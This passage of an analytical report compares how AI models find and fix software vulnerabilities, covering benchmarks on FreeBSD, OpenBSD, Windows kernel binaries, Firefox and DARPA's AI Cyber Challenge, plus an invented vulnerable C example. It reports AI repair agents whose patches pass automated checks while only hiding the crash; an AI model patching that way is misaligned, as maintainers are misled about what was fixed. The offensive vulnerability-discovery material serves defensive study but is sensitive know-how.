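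*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems at their owners' request), objects that Fort's set-up accounts for much of the models' success. His OpenBSD prompt told the models to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around, which is a large part of the answer. The FreeBSD flaw is a textbook case that probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Fort says that his results are an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan, but he argues that a good harness would isolate suspicious code anyway.

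Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much isolating the relevant function matters. Semgrep, which also sells a code scanner, gave five models eight attempts at each flaw with the whole file and eight with only the relevant function. With the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 identified the right function and how the overflow gets past the code's length handling in two of eight attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven, but proposed something else first each time. With the function alone, both models explained the mechanism in all eight attempts. With the whole OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw every time. With the function alone, it described the flaw completely once and got two of its three parts in the other seven attempts.

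Isolating the relevant code therefore accounts for most of the weaker models' success, but a defender can isolate code without knowing where the flaw is. Vidoc Security, another seller of security tools, describes how in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. The company asked the model to divide the file into pieces and then sent a separate agent to examine each one. For FreeBSD this produced 42 pieces, with the flaw in the thirtieth. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found it in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the H.264 flaw or one in the encryption library wolfSSL.

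Vidoc Security still chose the files. In *System Over Model*, Fort removed that help too, running a simple scanner with cheap models over the entire FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, the core programs of those operating systems. The scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that Fort did not claim to have found the OpenBSD one. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar tried Fort's scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result.

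Reading every function separately also gives a model many more chances to raise a false alarm. After a reader pointed out that one of Fort's small models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, he ran the repaired code through several of the small models three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120b called it safe every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called it vulnerable every time, often giving an argument that got the type of a number wrong. They had correctly described the real overflow in the old version, but a maintainer who received both reports would have had to check the code to know which was correct. If a model called all 42 pieces of the file vulnerable, it would produce one correct report and 41 wrong ones.

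### Many models on the same unpublished flaws

All these tests start from a list of known flaws, so a model gets no credit for finding a new one. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) instead had many models search the same code and compared what they found. The code, called Conduit to hide its identity, passes requests between applications and AI models. They scanned about 150 files written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Nobody had published the code's flaws, so the models could not have memorised them.

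Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and harness twice each and confirmed 265 security flaws, each with a different root cause. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 found the most, 160 over its two runs. The other 23 combinations found the 105 flaws that this combination missed. Thirty-eight of the flaws were each found by only one model.

Price was a poor guide to how many flaws a model found. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 105.5 flaws per run, at about 11 cents per confirmed flaw, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 76.5, at $1.34 each. Two models of similar size also differed widely. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 96, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion, averaged 21. These comparisons are rough because the models ran in different harnesses. Some of the 265 flaws may also matter less than they seem, since the models typically overstated severity and maintainers might accept some of the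 risks.

A defender with a weaker model can close much of the gap with a stronger one by writing better instructions, at least on this code. When simply asked to look for vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 averaged 80 flaws per run and the older open-weight model GLM-5.1 averaged 30.5. A longer prompt with a list of flaw types, examples of subtle attacks and advice on avoiding false alarms raised GLM-5.1's average to 71.5 but GPT-5.5's only to 86.5. Adding a map of which functions call each other raised the total further only for Gemma.

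Mythos was not in this comparison, but Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks it behind weaker models on one kind of web flaw. These flaws let a user see someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos came 15th out of 17 for the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model beat it. The ranking is uncertain because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and ran it in a product set up to look for many types of flaw. Still, it suggests that a model that is very good at difficult C code may not be the best at finding missing permission checks.

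### Repeating a search and mixing models

One run of a model is a poor measure of what it can find. In HoF-Bench, each model found about 12 to 20 more flaws in four passes than in one. When a model found a flaw, 62% of the time it missed that flaw in at least one of its four passes. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that an average run turned up between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two runs. The essay on Mythos cites an experiment by the hacker LiveOverflow in which small models found the same zero-days as large ones when he ran them several times, though he did not compare their false alarms.

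A defender can also split the extra passes among different models. One pass from each of the four leading models in HoF-Bench found 68 flaws on average, against 65 for four passes of the best one. The gain is small, and the researchers picked the four models after seeing the results. Mixing models can also be cheaper. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128.

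The combined totals for all models overstate the value of mixing models, because they also come from far more searching. The 84 flaws in HoF-Bench came from 40 passes, and the 265 in Conduit came from 48 runs. GLM-5.3 might have found many of the 105 flaws it missed if it had run 48 times itself.

Different models also share many blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which covers error review in general, compared two kinds of review on 150 known errors. One found 56 and the other 64. Together they found 85, fewer than the 96 or so expected if the two had been independent. In security, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that there were some samples that every model, general or specialised, got wrong. For example, the models tended to confuse weak encryption with passwords written into the code.

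More searching also produces more reports to check. Even after automatic triage, the models in HoF-Bench produced between three and four separate findings for each listed flaw they found. Nobody checked the remaining findings, so some may have been real flaws outside the list. On Conduit, where the researchers did check, between 5.5% and 34.5% of security reports were false or impossible to confirm, depending on the model. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* tested models on both vulnerable and safe code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 72 of the 78 vulnerable samples and 31 of the 72 safe ones.

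Models can filter their own reports, but they may discard correct ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its findings before submitting them, then checked 1,232 reports that the models had rejected. They judged 680 correct. Many were duplicates of findings the same model had kept, but the rejections still removed 455 confirmed security flaws and ordinary bugs from the totals, counted separately for each model.

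### Independent or ordered by difficulty

In the thousand-flaw example, two searchers either found flaws independently or both found the easiest ones first. If the ten models on HoF-Bench had searched independently and all 95 flaws had been equally hard, almost every flaw would have been found by some models and missed by others. If every model had found flaws strictly from easiest to hardest, all ten would have found the 38 that the weakest model found, and none would have found any that the best model missed. The table compares these predictions, calculated from each model's total, with the actual results.

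| Number of flaws | Independent, equally hard | Actual | Strictly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by all ten models | 0.2 | 21 | 38 |
| Found by at least one | 95 | 84 | 65 |
| Found by none | 0.03 | 11 | 30 |

The actual results are roughly halfway between the two. Simecek and colleagues found that a simple formula, the Rasch model from educational testing, describes them fairly well:

log-odds of finding a flaw = *α* + *strength of the scanner* − *difficulty of the flaw*

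where *α* sets the odds for an average scanner and an average flaw. A stronger scanner has better odds on every flaw, but luck decides each pass, so a weak one sometimes finds what a strong one misses. For instance, if one model has a 50% chance of finding a flaw and another is weaker by two units, the weaker one has a 12% chance. In four independent passes it would find the flaw about 40% of the time. Real passes help less than that, because a model that fails once is more likely than the formula implies to fail again.

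The formula cannot show whether a weaker model can find everything a stronger one can, because it gives every model some chance of finding every flaw. All ten models missed ten of the 95 flaws in both sets of four passes, a total of 80 attempts per flaw. Even if each attempt had a 2% chance of success, all 80 would fail 20% of the time. The formula also does not prove that models differ only in strength. Simecek and colleagues say that four passes are too few to separate several kinds of ability, and an earlier AISLE study of 50 models fitted three kinds.

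For web applications, the evidence is fairly encouraging for a weaker defender. The best cheap model in HoF-Bench found every JavaScript flaw, and a typical one found four-fifths. On Conduit, the best model missed 105 of the 265 flaws, so its finds did not include everything the other models found. But the results also don't fit a pattern of models searching independently for equally hard flaws. In that case, only about one flaw would have been found by just one model, whereas 38 were. A mixture of weaker models, run several times, should find most of what a stronger model finds in such code and some flaws that it misses.

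Large C programs look more like the case in which the defender cannot find the hardest flaws. If ten models each found a random 31% of the 45 C flaws, together they would miss about one, but the ten models in HoF-Bench missed nine. The type of flaw also matters within C. Small models can often recognise a copy without a length check, like the one in FreeBSD, when given the right function. They do much worse when a flaw depends on several pieces of code that each look correct, as in OpenBSD and the H.264 decoder.

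A stronger model does not necessarily find everything a weaker one can, even in C. AISLE credits itself and Anthropic with three FreeBSD CVEs each from around April 2026, and Fort says his system finds flaws in code that Mythos has already searched. These claims come from a competitor, and they do not show that Mythos would have missed the flaws if it had searched longer.

Two real projects, curl and the Firefox browser, allow a more direct comparison, because weaker AIs had searched them before Mythos did. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that other AI scanners had found a dozen or more vulnerabilities in curl, and that Mythos then found only one, of low severity. In Firefox, 271 of the 423 security fixes in April 2026 came from Mythos, even though Anthropic's weaker Claude Opus 4.6 had already found flaws there. Firefox is far more complicated than curl, and people and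 AI tools have checked curl unusually thoroughly. Opus 4.6 may have been unable to find the remaining flaws in Firefox, or it may not have searched for long enough.

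## Open-ended search: whether more computing makes up for less skill

A rediscovery test covers only part of the search for vulnerabilities. In HoF-Bench, for example, the researchers picked files that they already knew contained a flaw. An AI agent searching new code doesn't know where to look or whether there is anything to find. It has to choose which parts of the program to read, guess what could go wrong there, build an input that tests the guess, and judge from the result whether it has found a flaw. It also has to decide when to drop an idea and try another.

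A model that is somewhat worse at each step can be much worse overall. Suppose that finding the caption flaw in Lantern takes four steps, and that a strong model gets each step right 95% of the time and a weaker one 70% of the time. The strong model finds the flaw in 81% of its searches and the weaker one in 24%. More computing could make up for this, because ten searches would give the weaker model a 94% chance of finding the flaw at least once. But that figure assumes the searches are independent, and repeating them won't help if the weaker model skips the caption code every time.

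### Seven models on the Windows kernel

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of search with a test called DeepBinary. The test covers 12 parts of the Windows kernel, including the kernel's core and the drivers that read disks, draw windows and handle network traffic. Microsoft ships these only as binaries, so the models had no source code. The targets range in size from 1,097 to 34,984 functions.

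For each target, an agent got the binary, a disassembler (which turns machine code into readable instructions), a debugger for watching the kernel run, and a copy of Windows that it could crash any number of times. The researchers named the target in the prompt and asked for every valid, unique crash, but gave no hint about where to look or what type of flaw to expect. The agents had no internet access. Each search, which the researchers call a campaign, lasted until the model had written 3 million tokens, including its reasoning.

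To get credit, an agent had to submit a program that crashed Windows when an ordinary user ran it, and explain the cause. An automated judge reran the program on fresh copies of Windows. GPT-6 Sol then checked the explanation against the crash and merged reports of crashes that one small fix would resolve. Sol was also one of the models tested, and its maker, OpenAI, supported the experiments with a grant. The judging still seems sound. When the researchers attached false explanations to 30 real crashes, Sol rejected them all, and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same verdicts in these checks.

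The seven models submitted 334 reports, of which 248 described distinct flaws, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. In the table, serious flaws are those that could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. Most of the others let the attacker read memory or crash the machine.

| Model | Flaws found | Found in last million tokens | Serious flaws | Total cost | Cost per flaw |
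|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 43 | 24 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 14 | 18 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 1 | 5 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 2 | 9 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 8 | 2 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 5 | 5 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | 1 | $92 | $23 |

DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are open-weight models. GLM 5.3 had found more flaws than any other model in Conduit, the web software that Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned, so success on web code with the source available is weak evidence that a model will do well on kernel binaries.

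The weaker models found fewer flaws than Sol from the start, and they found fewer new ones as the search continued. Grok found 18 flaws in its first million tokens on each target, 6 in the second million and 1 in the third. DeepSeek found 10, 7 and 2. Sol found 51, 22 and 43, so it found more flaws in its last million tokens than Grok did in the whole test. Grok still submitted 12 reports in its last million tokens, but only one described a new and valid flaw, compared with all 18 of its reports in the first million.

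Sol's lead over Opus came entirely from three drivers that read disk images, files that hold the contents of a whole disk. Flaws are much denser in these drivers than elsewhere in the kernel. Sol found 99 there, Opus 39 and DeepSeek 11. In the other nine targets, Sol and Opus found 17 each and DeepSeek found 8. Sol therefore found about nine times as many flaws as DeepSeek where flaws were plentiful, but only about twice as many where they were scarce.

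Each model ran only once on each target, so luck affects these numbers. When Kim and colleagues repeated Sol's search, its highest and lowest totals with the same tools differed by up to 21% of the average. Variation of that size could change the ranking among the open-weight models but could not explain the gap between them and Sol.

### Reading the faulty function and missing the flaw

The researchers also recorded which functions each model had read. The 248 findings trace back to 154 faulty functions, and every model had read at least 47% of them. Opus read 90 of these functions and reported flaws in 52, while GLM read 113 but reported flaws in only 13. Across all the campaigns, the number of functions a model read had almost no correlation with the number of flaws it found.

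Of the findings, 110 still crashed the version of Windows that Microsoft released in September 2026, nine months after the version under test. For 77 of these, another model had read the same function by the same stage of its own search and never reported a flaw in it. Sometimes the model that missed the flaw was the stronger of the two. In one case, only GLM reported the flaw, after about 600,000 tokens, although all six other models had read the faulty function within their first 58,000.

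Kim and colleagues break down each model's total as follows:

flaws found = experiments × crashes per experiment × distinct flaws per crash

An experiment here means running a command or attaching a disk image on the test machine. Sol ran 13,283 experiments, crashed Windows in about 3.2% of them, and found 27 distinct flaws per 100 crashes. GLM ran about 12,600 experiments but crashed Windows in only 0.6% of them and found 17 flaws per 100 crashes. At those rates, GLM would need about nine times as many experiments to match Sol's total, which would cost about $45,000. It would probably need more experiments than that, because the easier flaws would run out first.

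Grok crashed Windows in 4% of its experiments, the highest rate of any model, but it ran only about 1,400 because it spent most of its effort reading code. More computing may not help it much, since it found only one flaw in its last million tokens.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues made the code harder for the same model to understand. They gave Sol 2 million tokens per target and took away its disassembler, though it could still read some machine code through the debugger. Sol experimented more, with 1,011 runs per target instead of 774, but found 23 flaws, compared with an average of 70 when it had the disassembler. When only the symbols (the names programmers gave to functions and data) were removed, Sol found 44. In the drivers that handle files and disks, Sol ran 45% more experiments without symbols, but the share that caused a crash fell from 4.0% to 1.5%.

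This matters for a weaker defender because defenders usually understand their own code better than outsiders do. Microsoft has the symbols, the source code and the people who wrote it. If a strong model finds over a third fewer vulnerabilities without symbols, giving a weaker model the full source might make up for much of its lack of skill. The experiment did not test this, and its estimate of the loss from removing symbols is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 4% to 54%.

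### How much one search leaves for another

A defender needs to find the same flaws as the attacker rather than match the attacker's total. The 110 findings that still worked in September 2026 cover 70 different flaws, because some models found the same ones. More than one model found only 16 of the 70. Sol found 46 of the 70, so the other six models together missed at least 30 of Sol's flaws. Sol missed 24 that the others found.

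Sol does not reliably find the same flaws twice either. In the experiment with different tools, it searched all 12 targets 11 times, once without symbols, once without the disassembler and nine times with one of three disassemblers. Each search found about 29 flaws that still worked in September, and together they found 125 different ones. Much of the low overlap between models therefore arises because there are far more flaws than any one search finds. The low overlap does not show that weaker models could never find the flaws Sol found, though the poor success rates of GLM's experiments suggest that some would take GLM a very long time.

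Between January and September 2026, Microsoft released fixes for 228 flaws that had been present in the tested version of the targets. The seven models together found only 58 of them. If Microsoft's finds and the models' finds were independent, the models found about a quarter of all the flaws in this code. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching by two equal sides starts to favour defence at one half, well above that share.

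Microsoft did better on the most serious flaws. Of the 64 serious findings, 48 were flaws it had repaired by September without help from this test. Updates had blocked another six in some other way, and ten still worked. Some of the models may have learned of a few flaws from the fixes, but Kim and colleagues estimate that this could explain at most 27 of the 248 findings. It seems that people who look for serious flaws in Windows do tend to find the same ones within nine months.

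### Whether cheap flaws add up

DeepSeek found flaws at an average cost of $11 each, against $37 for Sol, but its yield was falling. If each model's costs were spread evenly over the three million tokens, flaws found in the last million cost about $35 each with DeepSeek and $33 with Sol, so DeepSeek had already lost its price advantage. Finding 116 flaws with DeepSeek would therefore probably cost more than the roughly $1,300 implied by its average.

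The defender could instead run DeepSeek again from the beginning. For the price of Sol's 12 campaigns, DeepSeek could search all 12 targets about 20 times. It would match Sol's total of 116 flaws if each additional round found about five new ones. This seems possible because Sol's repeated searches kept finding new flaws, but Kim and colleagues ran DeepSeek only once per target. Even if DeepSeek matched Sol's total, many of the flaws it found might be different from Sol's.

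DeepSeek does better still if only serious flaws count. It found nine for $208, or $23 each, while Sol found 24 at $180 each. DeepSeek's finds were also worth more than Grok's at Microsoft's bug bounty rates ($68,000 against $57,500) and cost about a twentieth as much. A cheap model is therefore a sensible place to start for a defender with little money, though it is much less clear that it would be enough on its own.

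### Why each new flaw costs more

Fuzzing shows what more computing does when skill stays the same, because adding machines does not make a fuzzer more skilled. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws. But each doubling added only about the same number of new flaws, so finding new ones at a steady pace required exponentially more machines. They estimated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the discovery times from their runs, and assumed that the machines lost no time in coordinating, so a real search would need more computing than they estimated.

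Their formula starts, like Anderson's, from the probability that a random input triggers flaw number *i*, here called *p*ᵢ. The expected number of different flaws found after *n* inputs is

*S*(*n*) = *S* − Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*

where *S* is the total number of flaws and (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n* is the chance that flaw *i* has escaped every input so far. That chance stays close to one while *n* is much smaller than 1/*p*ᵢ, and drops almost to zero once *n* is much larger. A flaw that one input in a million triggers will therefore probably stay hidden through the first 100,000 inputs and almost certainly come to light within 10 million.

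Böhme and Falk argue that a few flaws in a typical program are very easy to trigger and a great many are very hard. In their simulation, about as many flaws take one to two million inputs to trigger as take two to four million, or four to eight million. Each doubling of *n* therefore uncovers the same number of new flaws. This does not hold if all flaws are equally hard to find or only one is left.

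Anderson's model leads to the same curve. Adding up his rate of *K*/*t* over time gives *K* times the natural logarithm of *t*, so each doubling of the testing time finds about 0.7*K* more flaws.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the cost with Google. Suppose it fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until a month passes without a new bug. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. (They also say that an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding one. At a steady five bugs per hundredfold increase, though, doubling the machines should find about 0.75 of a bug on average.)

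These diminishing returns protect a defender whose attacker has more computing power but no more skill. Suppose each doubling of the search finds two more flaws in Lantern, and an attacker can search 64 times as much as the maintainers. The attacker is then six doublings ahead and finds 12 flaws that the maintainers have not. The maintainers would have to search eight times as much to halve that lead, and 64 times as much to close it.

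As in Anderson's model, a tool that is ten times less likely to trigger each flaw needs ten times as many inputs. But skill can differ by much more than a factor of ten. A fuzzing specialist whose reaction Böhme and Falk collected observed that better methods can cut the computing needed to find a given bug by orders of magnitude. For instance, a fuzzer that uses a file format's grammar can reach more code with a fraction of the computing. A defender without such a tool might need thousands of times as many machines.

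### Whether AI agents follow the same rule

Going from one million tokens to two million is a doubling, but going from two million to three million is only about 0.6 of one. Under Böhme and Falk's rule, an agent should find about 0.6 times as many flaws in its third million tokens as in its second. In that third million, Grok should have found about 3.5 flaws but found 1, and DeepSeek should have found about 4 but found 2. These numbers are small enough that luck could explain the differences. Sol should have found about 13 but found 43, which does not fit the rule.

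An agent can break the rule because its attempts depend on one another. A purely random fuzzer doesn't use the results of earlier inputs, though many fuzzers do build on inputs that reached new code. An agent that has worked out how a driver reads its records can use that knowledge on the next function, and once it has found a mistake, it can look for the same one elsewhere. This may be why Sol did so well in the three drivers full of similar flaws, though the test does not establish the cause. Dependence between attempts can also hurt a weaker agent if it keeps returning to the same mistaken idea.

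The choice of tool may also affect how quickly the returns diminish. With the free disassembler Ghidra, Sol found 46 flaws on average in its first million tokens and 24 in its second. With IDA Pro it found 46 and then 39, and with Binary Ninja 41 and then 46. Kim and colleagues had only three searches with each tool, and two of the 12 targets accounted for most of the difference, so they cannot rule out chance. Still, a defender whose model seems to have stopped finding flaws should probably try a different tool before concluding that none remain.

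Attacks on networks, where an agent also has to find its own way, provide more evidence on budgets. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network without deliberately planting a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished but took longer and cost more, so extra time and money could make up for its lower skill. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Breaking into a network is a different task from finding new flaws in code, and the institute says its results show only the minimum the models can do.

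### Newer models

GPT-6.2 was released soon after the main DeepBinary experiments, and Kim and colleagues cite the release as an example of AI companies testing new models on the benchmark. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both versions get better results on hard tasks with fewer output tokens. If that also holds for finding flaws, an attacker with a fixed budget can do the equivalent of a longer search with each release. OpenAI had earlier described GPT-6 Astra as more token-efficient in security work than GPT-5.6 Sol.

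Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports how OpenAI's models did on flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine that were disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5%, also beating GPT-6 Astra, which is about two months older and five times the price per token. The test measures writing exploits for disclosed flaws, which is easier than finding new ones.

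In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, Infobae reports. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compared older models on its FrontierCyber tests, which use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

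### A stronger model on code that a weaker one has scanned

All this suggests that a stronger model will find flaws in code that a weaker model has already searched. Firefox is the best-documented case. In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic searched it with Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, according to PPC Land. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* (2026) says that the search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files. Mozilla fixed those flaws in Firefox 148. Version 150 then fixed another 271 that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

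Of the 271 Firefox flaws that Claude Mythos found, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning that ordinary use such as visiting a web page could trigger them, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the flaws were minor because the official notice credited only three CVEs to Claude. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla groups the flaws it finds itself under shared CVEs, and that three of these shared CVEs covered 316 flaws in Firefox 150. The three CVEs credited to Claude came from Anthropic's earlier reports.

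Mozilla bases those ratings on how Firefox crashed, because it does not usually write exploits to check. It also says that one high-severity flaw is seldom enough to take over the browser. But the flaws were not easy to find. One was 20 years old and another was 15. A third appeared only in a table with more than 65,535 rows and an unusual setting, and fuzzers had missed it for years.

The increase from 22 to 271 exaggerates what Mythos added, because Mozilla had also changed how it searched. Its early attempts with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be practical. After Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla built a harness on top of its fuzzing system. Each agent searched one file and had to write and run a test case for any flaw it suspected, so the harness could discard flaws it could not reproduce. Before switching to Mythos, Mozilla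 ran this harness with Opus 4.6 to look for ways to escape the sandbox that confines code from web pages. Mozilla reports that even Opus 4.6 found "an impressive amount of previously-unknown vulnerabilities".

Mozilla's monthly totals suggest that Mythos accounted for roughly 2.6 times as many Firefox security fixes as weaker models did, rather than the twelve times implied by comparing 271 with 22. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. February and March together had about 80 more fixes than usual, at a time when Opus 4.6 was the main new searcher. In April, other models in the same harness accounted for about 37 more, which brings the weaker models' total to about 117. Mythos accounted for the 271 and about 37 more that Mozilla fixed in other releases, or about 308 in total.

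This estimate is crude, because some of the extra fixes in February and March had other causes, and Mozilla may have searched harder with Mythos. But it broadly agrees with Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, who divided the credit between the harness and the model at "a cheap 50/50" on a podcast, according to notes published by jc-aiwiki. If the two contributed equally to a twelvefold increase, each multiplied the number of finds by about 3.5, which is somewhat more than the monthly totals suggest for the model.

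Under Böhme and Falk's rule, Opus 4.6 could not have found the rest with any reasonable amount of extra searching. Even if all 22 of its original finds had come from the last doubling of its search, finding 271 more at 22 per doubling would take over 12 further doublings, or about 5,000 times as much searching. But agents do not always follow that rule, and Opus clearly did better once it had Mozilla's harness. A fair test would have been a second complete scan with Opus 4.6 in that harness before Mythos began. Sol's repeated searches of Windows suggest that a second scan would have found many flaws that the first had missed.

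Mozilla says that each better model improved the whole process because it was better at finding flaws, building test cases and explaining what was wrong. The weaker models in DeepBinary failed at these same steps. A defender who has built a harness for a weaker model can switch to a stronger one with little extra work, as Mozilla did. Searching with the weaker model was therefore useful preparation, even though it missed hundreds of flaws.

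Weaker models may already have found nearly everything in curl that Mythos could find with the effort that went into its scan, which found only one minor flaw. Firefox had not reached that stage. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called its defects "finite" in April and said that defenders could finally find them all. In May, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found them all. Outsiders had reported 41 of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in April, so other people were still finding flaws while Mythos was searching.

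## Writing correct fixes, and whether fixing improves as fast as finding

Each flaw that Mythos found in Firefox stayed dangerous until somebody changed the code. A weaker model seems better suited to fixing flaws than to finding them, because it can start from a report that describes the flaw and an input that triggers it. But a model can stop that input from causing a crash without removing the flaw, and a stronger attacker might then find another way to exploit it.

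### From a crash to a patch

Suppose one of Lantern's maintainers gives an AI agent the image file that crashes the library and asks it to fix the flaw. To reproduce the flaw, the agent first builds Lantern with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program at an illegal memory access and reports the line responsible. It then opens the file with that build. This step can go wrong. *SoK* describes a flaw in systemd, the program that starts services on many Linux machines, that caused a crash only on the second run, so repair systems that ran each input once threw away correct results.

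The agent then looks for the cause, which may be far from the line that crashed. It proposes a change, rebuilds Lantern, and reopens the file that caused the crash. If the crash is gone, it runs the project's tests to check that ordinary images still open. When a step fails, the agent reads the error and tries another change. Finally, it should look for variants, meaning other inputs that reach the same mistake or other places where programmers made the same mistake.

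All seven finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge built some version of this loop, according to *SoK*. Every system checked that the program compiled and no longer crashed on the original input, and six ran the project's tests. They put much less effort into checking for variants. Only two fuzzed the repaired program, one for five minutes and the other for 25 seconds on only some patches. Lack of time was part of the reason, since a build could take eight minutes and the winning system allowed 30 minutes per flaw. For the network analyser Wireshark, building took up most of those 30 minutes.

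### Patches that pass every check

In this invented version of Lantern, both photos and their thumbnails can have captions. An agent has added the line marked as the patch.

```c
void copy_caption(char *box, char *text, unsigned len) {
    memcpy(box, text, len);            /* copies len bytes */
}

void read_photo(Image *im) {
    char box[256];
    if (im->caption_len > 256) return; /* the patch */
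    copy_caption(box, im->caption, im->caption_len);
}

void read_thumbnail(Image *im) {
    char box[256];
    copy_caption(box, im->thumb_caption, im->thumb_len);
}
```

The file that crashed Lantern had a 4,000-byte caption on the photo. Lantern now stops reading the photo before copying that caption, so the file no longer crashes it, and the project's tests pass because they use only short captions. But an attacker can still crash Lantern by moving the long caption to the thumbnail. The patch also stops Lantern from reading any photo with a long caption, so some of the hospital's scans may no longer open. A correct patch would pass `copy_caption` the size of the buffer and have it cut the text to fit. That would protect both functions that call it, along with any that call it later.

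Mistakes like these are common. *SoK* tested two agents on the 63 flaws that DARPA's organisers had planted in the final, giving them the crashing inputs and sanitizer reports. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal repair agent. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, and MultiRetrieval did so for 57. Two experts then read the patches and rejected 20 of Claude Code's and 26 of MultiRetrieval's. This lowered Claude Code's success rate from 84% to 52% and MultiRetrieval's from 90% to 49%.

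Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by putting a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. Others blocked only the path the test input took. In the image library libavif, a patch stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colour. In Wireshark, some patches relied on the length stated in a network packet without checking it, which is the original mistake in Lantern's caption code. Not all of these errors would help an attacker, but a maintainer would have to catch them all. The model calls for the two agents cost $120 and $222, while checking the patches took about a week of expert work for each agent.

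### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The contest tested finding and fixing together. In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA (2024) ran nearly 40 systems on planted flaws in five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. In the 2025 final, the seven remaining systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 48 scored tasks drawn from 24 open-source projects. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. In two-thirds of the tasks, the system got a recent code change to inspect, and in the rest it had to search the whole program. Most of the flaws were new but modelled on old ones, so that the language models could not have memorised the answers.

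A patch earned up to 6 points and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to 2, and late submissions earned less. Teams also earned points for judging other tools' bug reports and for linking each patch to the right flaw. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before it could get credit for patching it. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all seven teams, and *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that they also checked the patches by hand afterwards. Still, the penalty for wrong answers was mild. A team that was right only half the time on a task lost 6% of its points for that task, whereas a real maintainer would probably stop reading its reports.

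The table combines the results of all the teams. The semifinal results come from DARPA, and the final results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | about 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
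| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

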